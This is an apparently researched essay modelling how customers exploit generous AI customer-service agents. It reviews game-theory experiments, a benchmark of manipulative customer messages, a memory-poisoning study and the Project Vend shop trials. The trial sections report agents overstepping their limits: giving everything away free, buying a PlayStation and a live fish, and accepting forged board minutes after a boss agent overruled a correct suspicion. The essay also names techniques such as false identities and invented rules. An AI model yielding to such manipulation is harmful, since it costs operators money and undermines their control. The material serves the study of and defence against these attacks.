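| 7 days | 37 days | 1.9% | gain of £50,000 |

If the odds double every week, the operator fixes the agent a week before generosity becomes unprofitable. If they double every two days, generosity becomes unprofitable on day 11, 19 days before the fix, and nearly all the damage happens in those 19 days. The policy is still about £15,000 ahead on day 11. A 30-day lag is short enough only if the odds take more than 5.6 days to double.

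The 97% is unrealistic because it assumes that every customer would cheat if enough others did. If only 20% ever would, the share still reaches the break-even point in 11 days, but the loss falls to £93,000. If only 5% would, it takes 15 days. If fewer than 3.8% would, the policy never becomes unprofitable, however fast the technique spreads and however slowly the operator responds. The number of people willing to cheat therefore affects whether the shop loses money more than it affects how soon the losses begin.

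Imitation strength limits how fast a trick spreads. If customers compare notes once a week with one other person and β is 0.02 per pound, the odds of using a trick worth £5 double every 97 days, and the odds of using a £50 trick double every 10.5 days. However much the trick is worth, the odds cannot double faster than every 4.9 days at that rate of comparison, because people cannot copy what they have not yet heard about. For the odds to double every two days, people would have to compare notes at least every three days or use a channel that reaches many people at once, such as an online post. The model of one-to-one comparisons does not describe such channels.

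Lowering the cap on refunds from £50 to £25 helps the shop in two ways. It doubles the odds at which the shop breaks even, so the odds must double once more to reach that point. It also makes the trick less attractive to copy. In the example with weekly comparisons, the odds would take 20 days to double instead of 10.5, and the time to break-even would rise from 56 days to 125. When imitation is strong, people copy the trick anyway, so the cap delays break-even by only one doubling time.

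### Generosity that adjusts to the number of exploiters

The operator could let the agent demand proof only while false claims are common, instead of waiting for a fix. The earlier result that this policy keeps exploiters near the break-even share assumes that the agent responds immediately. The response may be delayed because a false claim for a broken lamp looks like a true one, and the operator may learn that it was false only from an audit or a returned parcel.

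Suppose, again as an illustration, that the operator sees the share of exploiters one week late. The agent demands proof when the reported share is above 3.8% and stops when it is below, and exploiters give up under the strict policy as fast as they multiplied under the generous one. The share then rises and falls in a four-week cycle, with two weeks of each policy. It overshoots the limit because exploiters keep multiplying for a week after they pass it. It undershoots because the strict policy continues for a week after the share falls below the limit, and honest customers must provide proof unnecessarily during that week.

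The swings are larger when the delay spans more doubling times. If the odds double every week, the share moves between 2% and 7.4%, and the shop loses about £2,000 per cycle compared with demanding proof all the time. If they double every two days, the share moves between 0.4% and 31%, and the shop loses £27,500 per cycle. So an operator who switches exactly at the break-even share always loses money if there is any delay.

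The agent should switch to asking for proof early enough that the share of exploiters reaches the break-even point only when the change takes effect. With a one-week delay, it should switch at 2% if the share doubles weekly and at 0.35% if it doubles every two days. In the second case, the shop gains £22,000 per cycle instead of losing £27,500. With a 30-day delay and doubling every two days, the agent would have to switch when one claimant in 800,000 was an exploiter, a share too small for any audit to detect. Then only a shorter delay or a stricter policy from the beginning can help.

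Han and colleagues describe the same loop for systems that classify people. People change the features on which a system judges them, the data shift, and the developers retrain it. Few formal models include adaptation on both sides. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which users decide how closely to monitor an AI developer, while developers decide whether to provide a safe product or a cheaper unsafe one. Users copy other users who do well, and developers copy other developers who do well. The population settles into one of three states: unsafe products that nobody adopts, unsafe products that many people adopt, or safe products that many people adopt. The third state occurs when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still manage to check occasionally.

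In this model the users are at risk of exploitation, so a shop has to swap the roles and treat itself as the party that checks. One attractive strategy is for a user to monitor every round until the developer has behaved well several times in a row, and then check only occasionally. Over 20 rounds, with three good rounds needed to earn trust and a 10% chance of a check in each later round, this takes 76% less monitoring than checking every round. A support agent could do the same by asking new customers for proof every time and regular customers only occasionally.

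But developers in the model are either always safe or always unsafe. None behaves well until users trust it and then cheats, which is the obvious way for a customer to exploit such a policy. Users and developers also respond to current earnings without delay, so the model cannot produce the overshoot.

### When a fix leaves the community in place

Only the first technique has to spread from 0.1% of claimants. A fix makes that technique useless, but the chat group where people shared it remains. Suppose 1% of claimants read that group when someone posts the next technique, and all of them try it. The odds then need to increase only fourfold, which takes four days if they double every two days and 14 days if they double weekly. If 2% of claimants read the group, the times are two days and seven days.

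So with weekly doubling, a 30-day lag that was short enough for the first technique is too long for the second. This can happen without the operator becoming slower or the people in the group becoming greedier, because they already know each other and have seen that the shop's agent makes mistakes. To fix the agent before generosity stops paying, the operator would have to respond to the second technique within two weeks, or within one week if the group has grown to 2%.

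This affects what kind of fix is worth making. If the agent stops accepting one story about a broken lamp, the group can look for another. If it asks for a photograph of the lamp, or allows each customer only one refund a year without a photograph, all such stories lose their value at once, and the group may have nothing left to share. But honest customers lose the generous treatment too. The narrow fix protects them, but the operator then has to outpace the group again, each time from a worse starting position.

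### When exploiters keep a technique private

Exploiters have a reason not to share their techniques. A customer who can get a £50 refund every week would collect £2,600 in a year if nobody noticed. If she posts the method publicly and the operator fixes the agent 30 days later, she gets about four more refunds, worth £200. This reason becomes stronger the more reliably an operator reacts to popular techniques.

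Secrecy is hard to maintain, however, because exploiters face a social dilemma of their own. Telling one friend does an exploiter almost no harm, since one more user hardly changes when the operator fixes the problem, and the friend may return the favour. But if everyone tells a friend, the technique becomes common, the operator notices, and they all lose it. Some people also have reasons to publish, such as an audience or a grudge against the shop. A technique that many customers can find by themselves is not worth keeping secret, because someone else will probably post it.

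While a technique stays private, the growth rate r is zero, and the break-even formula alone decides the outcome. If one claimant in 1,000 uses it once, the shop loses £50 on every 1,000 claims and gains nearly £2,000 from the others, so it can ignore the problem. But private users can repeat their claims, and they have reason to, since they do not expect the technique to last forever. If each of them makes 50 false claims, the loss per exploiter is £2,500, and the break-even share drops to 0.08%. One exploiter in 1,000 is then too many, even though nobody has copied the technique. Faster updates help little here, because the operator may not know there is anything to fix. A record of each customer's past claims would help more, at least until exploiters start opening new accounts.

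## Controlled tests: people and scripted customers against cooperative machines

The models so far assume that people will exploit a generous partner when they gain from it. The second of the four claims applies this assumption to machines, and experimenters can test it by paying people to play the same game against a person and against a program. Such games leave out most of what happens in a shop, but they keep the rules and the money the same, so a difference in behaviour must come from what people think they are playing against.

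### Games played once

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one game, once, against an anonymous person or an AI agent, and knew which. They received $0.50 for taking part and could earn up to $2 more. The AI agent was a simple program set to cooperate as often as people had cooperated with each other in the same game, so on average it was as generous as a human partner.

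The game closest to a refund is the Trust game, which 403 people played. The first player can stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for herself and none for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The second player is in roughly the position of a customer dealing with an agent that pays claims without proof, because the other side has already been generous and she decides whether to take advantage of it.

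Among second players, 75% of those with a human partner chose the equal split instead of taking everything, compared with 34% of those with an AI partner.

Mistrust cannot explain this. Of the second players with an AI partner, 83% had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79% of those with a human partner. By the time they chose, they knew that their partner had cooperated. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, trusted AI partners about as often as human ones.

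The other games vary what a player gains by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has the usual structure, with 70 points each if both cooperate, 30 each if both defect, and 100 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. In Chicken, two defectors get nothing, while a lone cooperator still gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100, so the defector outscores the partner but earns less money than by cooperating. The table shows how often people cooperated.

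| Game and decision | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply like to beat machines. If they did, they would defect more against an AI agent even when defecting earned them less. The six-point gap is small enough to be chance, so Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit machines for the money.

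The evidence is stronger for the Trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. A gap as large as the one among second players in the Trust game would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The 13-point gaps in the other two games pass the usual 5% threshold because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Both gaps would narrowly miss the threshold in a two-sided test.

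A first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, since if she expects an equal split, she can earn 70 points by trusting instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed the Reciprocity game, which 326 people played. The first player passes the turn to the second, who can take a safe payoff or risk her own money by passing the turn back, which cannot earn her any more. If the turn comes back, the first player has relied on her partner's kindness and received it. She then either splits the money equally, for $1 each, or takes $2 and leaves nothing. Of the first players who reached this decision, 22% shared with an AI agent and 43% with a person, though these groups had only 51 and 49 people.

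### What the games imply for a shop

These rates don't predict how often customers will make false claims. Taking all 100 points broke no rule, required no lie and cost the partner $1.40, and a quarter of the second players did it even when their partner was a person. If a quarter of customers cheated human staff, shops could never have afforded to refund small claims without proof.

The ratio between how often people exploit machines and how often they exploit other people may carry over better. Suppose that 2% of a shop's claimants would cheat a human clerk. In the Trust game, people exploited the machine 2.7 times as often as they exploited a person. At that ratio, 5.4% of claimants would cheat a machine, well above the lamp shop's break-even share of 3.8%. The ratio in the Reciprocity game was 1.4, which would give 2.7%, and generosity would still pay. It is hard to say which game a refund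 resembles more, and the ratio for real refunds could lie outside this range.

A shop's agent also differs from the program in these games because somebody else bears its losses. Karpus and colleagues tested this in four more experiments, where 422 people played the Trust game and 214 played Chicken. They told half the participants that the agent's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and told the other half nothing about how the agent reasoned. Participants in the Trust game still exploited the agent. More people cooperated in Chicken than before, which Karpus and colleagues attributed to both weaker exploitation and greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

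People may care little about harming an unnamed institution. Other researchers have found that people share more with a computer when they know its earnings determine another person's pay. Customers might therefore hold back from exploiting a small family shop's agent but not an airline's, although nobody in these experiments could see a person lose money through the machine.

The participants were probably not typical shoppers either. Of the 5,618 people who logged in, 2,713 failed a comprehension test that screened out bots and careless readers. That failure rate is within the normal range for online experiments, but everyone who remained had just shown that they could work out the payoffs, and such people may be more inclined to act on them.

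### Guilt, and a different result in Japan

Participants in the Reciprocity game who took everything from a kind AI agent reported significantly less guilt than those who did the same to a kind person. This would explain why people cooperate less with machines than with strangers they will never meet again. If so, people who feel guilty about exploiting machines should exploit them less.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared them with the earlier American participants.

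The Japanese second players in the Trust game shared with a person 66% of the time and with an AI agent 56% of the time, a gap of 10 points compared with 41 among Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated 41% to 42% of the time with either kind of partner. They treated other people much as the Americans did, so they were not simply more cooperative in general.

Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent also reported more guilt than Americans who did so, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. They felt angrier and more disappointed as well. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5 for guilt, while Japanese participants reported similar feelings whether they had exploited a person or a machine.

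The study gives stronger evidence that the two countries differ than that Japanese people do not exploit machines. Across both games, among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with AI agents and 69% with people. That gap could be due to chance, but the study had only a 23% probability of detecting a real gap of that size, so a modest tendency to exploit machines may exist in Japan too. The difference between the countries is statistically clear in the Trust game and in the combined data, but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

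Guilt is a plausible but unproven explanation. Karpus and colleagues call the link correlational. They compared guilt only among people who had taken the money, so the scores don't measure how guilty the people who held back would have felt. The samples also differed in more than nationality, since the Japanese participants came from a different recruitment website and took part later. The Trust game result did hold when the researchers controlled for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory.

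A shop's break-even share of cheaters stays the same from country to country, but the actual share may not. If the same illustrative 2% of claimants would cheat a human clerk, the Japanese ratio of 1.3 in the Trust game implies that 2.6% would cheat the agent. The same generous agent could therefore make money in Japan but lose it in the United States.

### Playing more than once

All these participants met their partner once and had nothing to lose by exploiting it. In the theory, generous players rely on repetition, because a partner who cheats loses later favours. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played the game repeatedly against programs that followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents but less than the generous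 programs. People refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, although refusing cost them money too.

So people who deal with the same partner repeatedly can reward generosity, which the one-shot games give them no selfish reason to do. Like the generous strategies in the theory, the generous programs in this experiment punished defection, though mildly.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) helps explain how a partner who cares only about money could come to cooperate. In its model, two players repeat the donation game many times, each with a strategy that depends on the last round. Players occasionally consider a slightly altered strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it raises his own earnings. Another type of learner adopts changes that raise the players' combined earnings while both earn about the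 same, but when one pulls ahead, she is more likely to look for changes that narrow the gap.

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two selfish learners came to cooperate in only about 6% of the simulations, and most pairs got stuck defecting. When one learner had the two aims instead, most pairs came to cooperate, even though the other was still learning only to increase its own earnings.

This worked even when both players began by always defecting. At first, their earnings are equal but low, so the learner with two aims starts to cooperate occasionally, which slightly lowers her earnings. She then makes her cooperation depend on his. Once cooperating earns the selfish learner the most against her strategy, he gradually switches to it. Her aim of equal earnings stops him from exploiting her.

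This is hard for a shop's agent to copy for two reasons. First, the learner has to compare the two players' earnings, and a false claim hides the difference between them. An agent that believes the lamp arrived broken thinks the refund has made the two sides even. Second, the partner has to try many small changes and see what each brings him, but a customer who buys two lamps a year has few chances to learn that honesty benefits them. Customers of a subscription service or a supermarket app would have more chances.

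The model's outcome also depends on how quickly players change the way they learn. Selfish learning does best if they can do this about as quickly as they change their strategies. If ways of learning change slowly, selfish learning loses out because a concern for fairness has time to win over the partner. McAvoy and colleagues report that selfish learning cannot fully explain how people behaved in a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which earning more conflicted with fairness. This fits the way people punished the extortionate programs.

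Repetition may not help when people know that their partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that algorithms could learn to draw people into cooperation in repeated games as long as the people believed they were playing with a person, but cooperation collapsed when they knew the truth. A more recent robot talked to its partners and did not hide that it was a machine. It achieved more efficient cooperation with people than people achieved among themselves, but people still cooperated with it less than with each other. A shop that tells customers they are chatting with an AI agent may therefore benefit less from long relationships than the theory suggests.

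The one-shot and repeated results are consistent if people restrain themselves towards a machine mainly when they expect it to treat them differently next time. With a human clerk, embarrassment may also hold them back. An agent that forgets each customer when the chat ends gives them neither reason to hold back.

### How readily language models concede

The machines in these games followed fixed rules, but most new customer-service agents run on large language models, which have no numerical setting for generosity. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how such models and people bargain.

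In their game, three players trade coloured chips. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1. A player who values a blue chip at $0.20 can gain by selling it to someone who values it at $0.90, and the price determines how they split the $0.70. Each player makes three offers, and the others accept or reject them. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, who kept their gains, and then had groups of AI players start from the same chips and values. The AI players used OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

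In the version with three colours, language models captured 62% of the largest possible gain and people 59%, but they bargained differently. People proposed trades that looked fair, and their partners often turned them down. GPT-4o made more cautious offers that left more of the gain to the other side, and the other models usually accepted. A program written for this game made aggressive offers that the others often rejected, but it still did best, with 74% to 80% of the possible gain.

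The language models lost little by conceding because their partners were other language models that conceded in return. People and models never played each other, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a person who has noticed this habit bargains with a model. The Trust game results suggest that some people would take the better offers and give nothing back. The models also date from 2024, and giving up part of a gain on a blue chip is very different from paying a refund that the rules forbid.

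### Scripted customers

Zhang tested concessions in customer service more directly, by sending language models messages in which a customer tries to get something that the operator's policy does not allow. The benchmark, released as a preprint in December 2025, has 100 such messages, ten for each of ten kinds of service, including an airline, a bank and a hotel. The messages use five types of technique, including claiming a false identity and disguising the request. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each answered every message once.

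Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then served as judges, scoring every reply from 0 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Zhang counts a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the customer. The rates below for each kind of service are averages over all five models and both judges.

| Kind of service | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Airline | 56% |
| Hotel front desk | 28% |
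| Bank, car dealer, electronics retailer | 13% to 17% |
| Housing, healthcare, second-hand marketplace | 2% to 6% |

Success rates also varied by model. Zhang puts them, after adjusting for the kind of service and the judge, at 26.5% against DeepSeek, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14% against Gemini, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude. GPT-5 was exploited more often than its predecessor GPT-4o, so an operator cannot assume that a newer model is harder to exploit. The most effective family of techniques succeeded 26% of the time and the least effective 10%.

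These differences can decide whether generosity is profitable. If all of the lamp shop's exploiters used messages like these, each tried once, and failed attempts cost nothing, the shop would break even when exploiters made up 13% of claimants with an agent running on the most exploitable model, and 38% with the least exploitable. But real customers can try again. If each exploiter sent five different messages, and each message had an independent chance of success, the break-even shares would drop to about 5% and 12%. The chances are probably not independent, since an agent that refuses one trick may refuse a similar one, so the real figures would lie between those for one attempt and those for five independent attempts.

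"Success" also covers more than refunds. Some of the messages ask for private information instead of money, and an agent scores 4 if it agrees to a request while admitting that it lacks the authority to carry it out. The models could not issue refunds or open a customer's record, so the test measures what they say they will do. A real agent could do more harm if it has access to payments, or less if a separate program checks each one.

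The table of services is less reliable than it looks because Zhang tested each service with only ten messages and one set of instructions for the agent. The instructions also differ in more than the type of business. Zhang told the airline agent to be agreeable and to follow all airline policies, without listing them, but forbade an online store's agent to create discounts. A high rate for airlines may therefore partly reflect this wording, and a company that gave its agent clear limits might see a much lower one.

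The scoring also has problems. Two of the five models helped score their own replies. The Claude judge sometimes refused to score disguised messages, and Zhang says in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand and in another that the main analysis left them out. But the two judges ranked the families of technique in nearly the same order, which makes the comparison between families more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

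### Whether one technique works on several models

A shared technique can spread further if the same message works on different models, because a customer who learns it at one company can then use it at many others. Zhang reports success rates for each model and for each kind of service, but not for each message on each model, so we can't tell directly from these results whether the same message works across models.

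The averages limit how much the models' failures could have overlapped, but they leave a wide range. The five success rates add up to 78%, so with 100 messages, each successful message could have fooled only one model. At the other extreme, the six or seven messages that fooled Claude could also have fooled all the others.

The airline messages had a 56% success rate across five models, so the average message worked on 2.8 of them. Some messages must therefore have worked on at least three, unless the two judges disagreed so much that the average misleads. At least for the airline, then, changing the model would not have reliably stopped a known technique. At the other end of the range, the second-hand marketplace had a rate of about 2%, or one success for every ten messages tried on all five models.

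These calculations hold the agent's instructions fixed, but companies write their own. A message that works on one airline's agent might fail on a competitor's agent that uses the same model with stricter instructions. Techniques probably transfer best between companies that share both a model and a supplier's template. Zhang did not vary the instructions within a service, so the benchmark provides no evidence on this.

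None of these experiments let users pass techniques to each other. Participants in the one-shot games each played once and never heard how others had done, and Zhang wrote the messages in advance. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether people exploit machines and whether techniques work, but not on the third claim, that techniques spread.

A fairly simple experiment could test that claim. Groups of people would deal one after another with an agent that has a hidden weakness, and only some groups could leave a note for the next. If exploitation rose faster in the groups with notes, the experimenters could estimate the imitation strength β from how the rise depended on the size of the gain. They could also patch the agent halfway through to see how quickly the groups found another weakness.

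### Agents that remember past customers

Memory was the remedy in several of the models, since an agent that recognises repeat claimants can stop paying them. But an agent can also draw the wrong lesson from its stored cases. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models act when their memory contains both sound and misleading entries. It covers seven fields, including customer service, and 36 types of mistake.

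Two of the mistakes in customer service are opposites. In the first, the agent has paid small refunds because checking them cost too much, and it turns this into a rule to approve every claim below 15 to 20 yuan without investigating. In the repeated game, an agent that always forgives like this cannot withstand any exploiters. In the second mistake, the agent has stored a forum post claiming that customers who return many items and ask for refunds without sending the goods back are always after free products. It then proposes to automatically refuse such requests from anyone with a return rate above 15%.

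The second mistake shows how exploiters can harm honest customers without contacting the shop. A rumour that abuse is common is enough to make the agent strict, so it refuses someone who often returns shoes because they don't fit. In both examples, though, the person asking seems to be a staff member who wants a procedure, so the agent is advising the operator rather than dealing with a customer.

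To measure how often models make mistakes, Xie and colleagues wrote 108 test questions, three for each type of mistake, and gave the models a prepared memory to draw on. They then asked two more rounds of similar questions and added each model's answers to its memory after each round. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer showed the mistake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a bad answer to 27% of the first-round questions without the memory and to 67% with it. The rate for one of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 51% to 85%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the nine models with memory, at 49%. These rates cover all seven fields, including health and road traffic, so the rate for refunds alone could be higher or lower. The researchers also wrote the misleading entries to be persuasive and put them in the memory themselves, whereas exploiters in a real shop would have to build them up through their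 own claims.

In some runs, Xie and colleagues added a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. With this feedback, GPT-5's rate of bad answers rose from 49% in the first round to 78% in the third, compared with 59% in the third round without feedback. Customers could well give similar feedback, since they are likely to be pleased by an undeserved refund and annoyed by having to send a photograph. An agent that learned from their satisfaction ratings would then learn to grant undeserved refunds.

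If the agent keeps one memory for all its customers, exploitation can also grow without social learning. One customer's successful false claim becomes a precedent that makes the agent readier to pay the next, even if the two never communicate. The benchmark does not include an agent with one memory for separate customers, so this is a guess about what would happen in a shop.

Xie and colleagues tried two defences. Telling the models to treat their memories critically lowered the average rate of bad answers in the first round from 76% to 56%. Giving them a tool for correcting misleading memories, along with a web search to check facts, usually worked better. It cut GPT-5's first-round rate from 49% to 16%, but with biased feedback the rate was back at 46% by the third round. The tool would probably help less with refunds, because a web search can check a medical fact but not whether a particular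 lamp arrived broken.

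## Field trials: shops run by an AI agent

In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let versions of Anthropic's language model Claude run small shops in offices. Customers could pass tricks on to one another, unlike players in the laboratory experiments. Customers wrote to the agent on the workplace chat service Slack, mostly where colleagues could read along, so a deal that one person got was often visible to others. The trials therefore provide evidence on whether people exploit generous machines and whether exploit techniques spread. They provide little evidence on the break-even share because the companies published few figures on what each concession cost.

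### The first shop

The first shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office and, according to Inc.'s *that time ai ran a passive income small business*, ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered requests, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

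Anthropic reports that its employees, who were not typical shoppers, tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, adds that employees made up their own codes and that one of them got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, recalls that the agent "kept getting scammed by our employees". One of them got $200 out of it by claiming that it had already promised a discount.

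The discount codes could spread without much learning, because a colleague could use one without knowing how the first person had obtained it. The false claim about a promised discount is an exploit technique in the full sense, since the next person would have to learn the story and repeat it. Anthropic did not publish how many people used either, or how quickly use grew, so nobody can estimate the imitation strength β from this shop.

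The clearest case of copying began when an engineer asked for a tungsten cube, and soon nearly everyone in the office wanted one. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and on one day in April its net worth fell by 17%, the steepest loss of the trial. Customers who accepted the quoted prices had not exploited anyone, so honest buying alone could have caused that loss.

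Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so the old technique worked again and users didn't need a new one. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this first version, and suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

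### How one customer's deal became the next one's starting point

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the start-up had installed seven machines run by AI agents at AI companies and similar firms. The machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, and the agents ran on six models. On most days, users at each site tried several times to fool the agent. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

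One exchange shows social learning among customers. During a promotion the agent had launched, a customer asked whether he could pay now and choose his goods later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer called this a great deal and asked for 1,000 of them. The agent misunderstood him at first, but after he corrected its arithmetic, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. On paper the shop had lost $49,000, three and a half times the combined sales of all seven machines. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders from the promotion.

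In the models of imitation, people copy a strategy unchanged, but this customer multiplied it by 1,000. If later users of a technique ask for more than the first ones did, the loss per exploiter grows as the technique spreads, and the break-even share falls. In the lamp shop, the break-even share would drop from 3.8% to 2% if exploiters asked for twice as much.

Andon Labs found that reminders to make a profit, whether from its own staff or from well-meaning customers, helped counter the constant exploitative requests. During the promotion, a customer whom the agent regarded as a trusted adviser had warned it about its finances.

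This suggests a kind of frequency dependence that the break-even formula leaves out, because the formula assumes that the agent treats every claimant the same way however many exploiters there are. In these offices, pressure from some customers could make the agent more generous to everyone, and objections from others could make it stricter. This effect would matter less in an ordinary shop, where customers can't see each other's chats and have no reason to defend the owner's profits.

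### Procedures and an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with more machines, including some in New York and London, and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could compare prices in a web browser. Anthropic did not train a special shopkeeping model or add new defences against manipulation.

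The company also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times that number.

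Those percentages are not enough to tell whether the shop became less generous. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of 25% and 10 full refunds on items of the same price. Cutting 80 discounts would save the price of 20 items, but tripling the refunds would cost the same amount. Anthropic did not publish the numbers behind the percentages, or say how many of the refunds went to people whose orders had really gone wrong. It concedes that the business may have started to make money despite the boss. Both agents ran on the same model, so the boss shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

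According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. It had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Its quotes became more realistic, but prices rose and waits grew longer. This affected honest customers too, as it does when a shop asks everyone for proof. Clearer instructions also made the agent less likely to give unwise discounts.

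The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with sharp losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Part of the improvement came from a change in the customers' behavior. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague had won an election to be its chief executive, and others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

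This resembles the theoretical case in which a fix stops one technique but leaves the group that shared it in place. But the models don't include boredom. In them, people give up exploitation only by chance or when something else is at least as rewarding. Anthropic's employees exploited the agent largely for fun, and got bored. Customers who want money would probably not tire of a £50 refund so easily, so an ordinary shop can't count on its exploiters losing interest.

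### The newsroom trial

When testing inside the company slowed, Anthropic gave the agent to new testers in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the trial, which began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It relied on customers to pay honestly, and the agent had a starting balance of $1,000.

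The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the original shop. At first its Slack channel had only a handful of colleagues, and the agent was strict. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions and rejected requests for cigarettes and underwear.

Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and the agent gradually gave in. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with it over several hours, trying to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine. It eventually announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused the agent of breaking it, and demanded that the agent stop charging for goods. The agent cut all its prices to zero. Around the same time, it bought a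 PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, a second version took over, running on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as its boss. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices or take special orders. Then Long returned with forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated. Cash ordered it to demand confirmation from people in the newsroom, but after further discussion Cash accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The trial lasted three weeks, so the new version held out for at most two.

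### Checks inside and outside the conversation

In the newsroom trial, the boss agent made things worse by overruling Claudius, which had recognised the forgery. An approval step is of little use if the approver runs on the same model as the agent and an exploiter can talk to it, directly or through the agent.

A human check worked better in one of Andon Labs' offices. Someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and the agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to confirm each purchase. A person also had to approve purchases in the first version of the newsroom shop, but the PlayStation arrived anyway. The approver there was Joanna Stern, the journalist running the trial and writing about it, who had little reason to protect the shop's money, so the check gave little protection.

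The second version could place orders of up to $80 by itself, so an exploiter would need at least 13 orders to spend the starting balance of $1,000. This limit slows the losses from bad purchases, but it cannot protect goods already in the fridge if the agent can set their price to zero. Anthropic's shops also had a tool for collecting payment before ordering an item, which protects the shop against customers who order something and then don't pay, but not against prices that are too low.

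When Seymour Cash reduced discounts, refunds and credits increased. A customer who wants a free item will accept it as a discount, a refund or a credit, so a shop that wants to limit concessions needs to limit each kind.

### Was it the number of exploiters?

The newsroom trial may not be an example of frequency dependence, even though the agent did well with a few users and was ruined by many. The journalists were there to test the agent, including the first handful, who asked for cigarettes and a games console. The share of exploiters could therefore have been close to 100% throughout, while their number rose more than tenfold.

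The number of users could matter on its own because the concession they won applied to everyone. A false claim in the lamp shop benefits only the customer who makes it, but the newsroom agent gave in to Barry by setting the price to zero for everybody, so his colleagues could take free snacks without lying or learning how he had done it. If each user had a 2% chance of finding a way to make everything free, the chance of at least one success would be 10% in a group of five and 76% in a group of 70. Biologists would call this density dependence. Honest customers would not reduce the risk, so a large shop whose agent can change prices for everyone would be in danger even if very few of its customers were exploiters.

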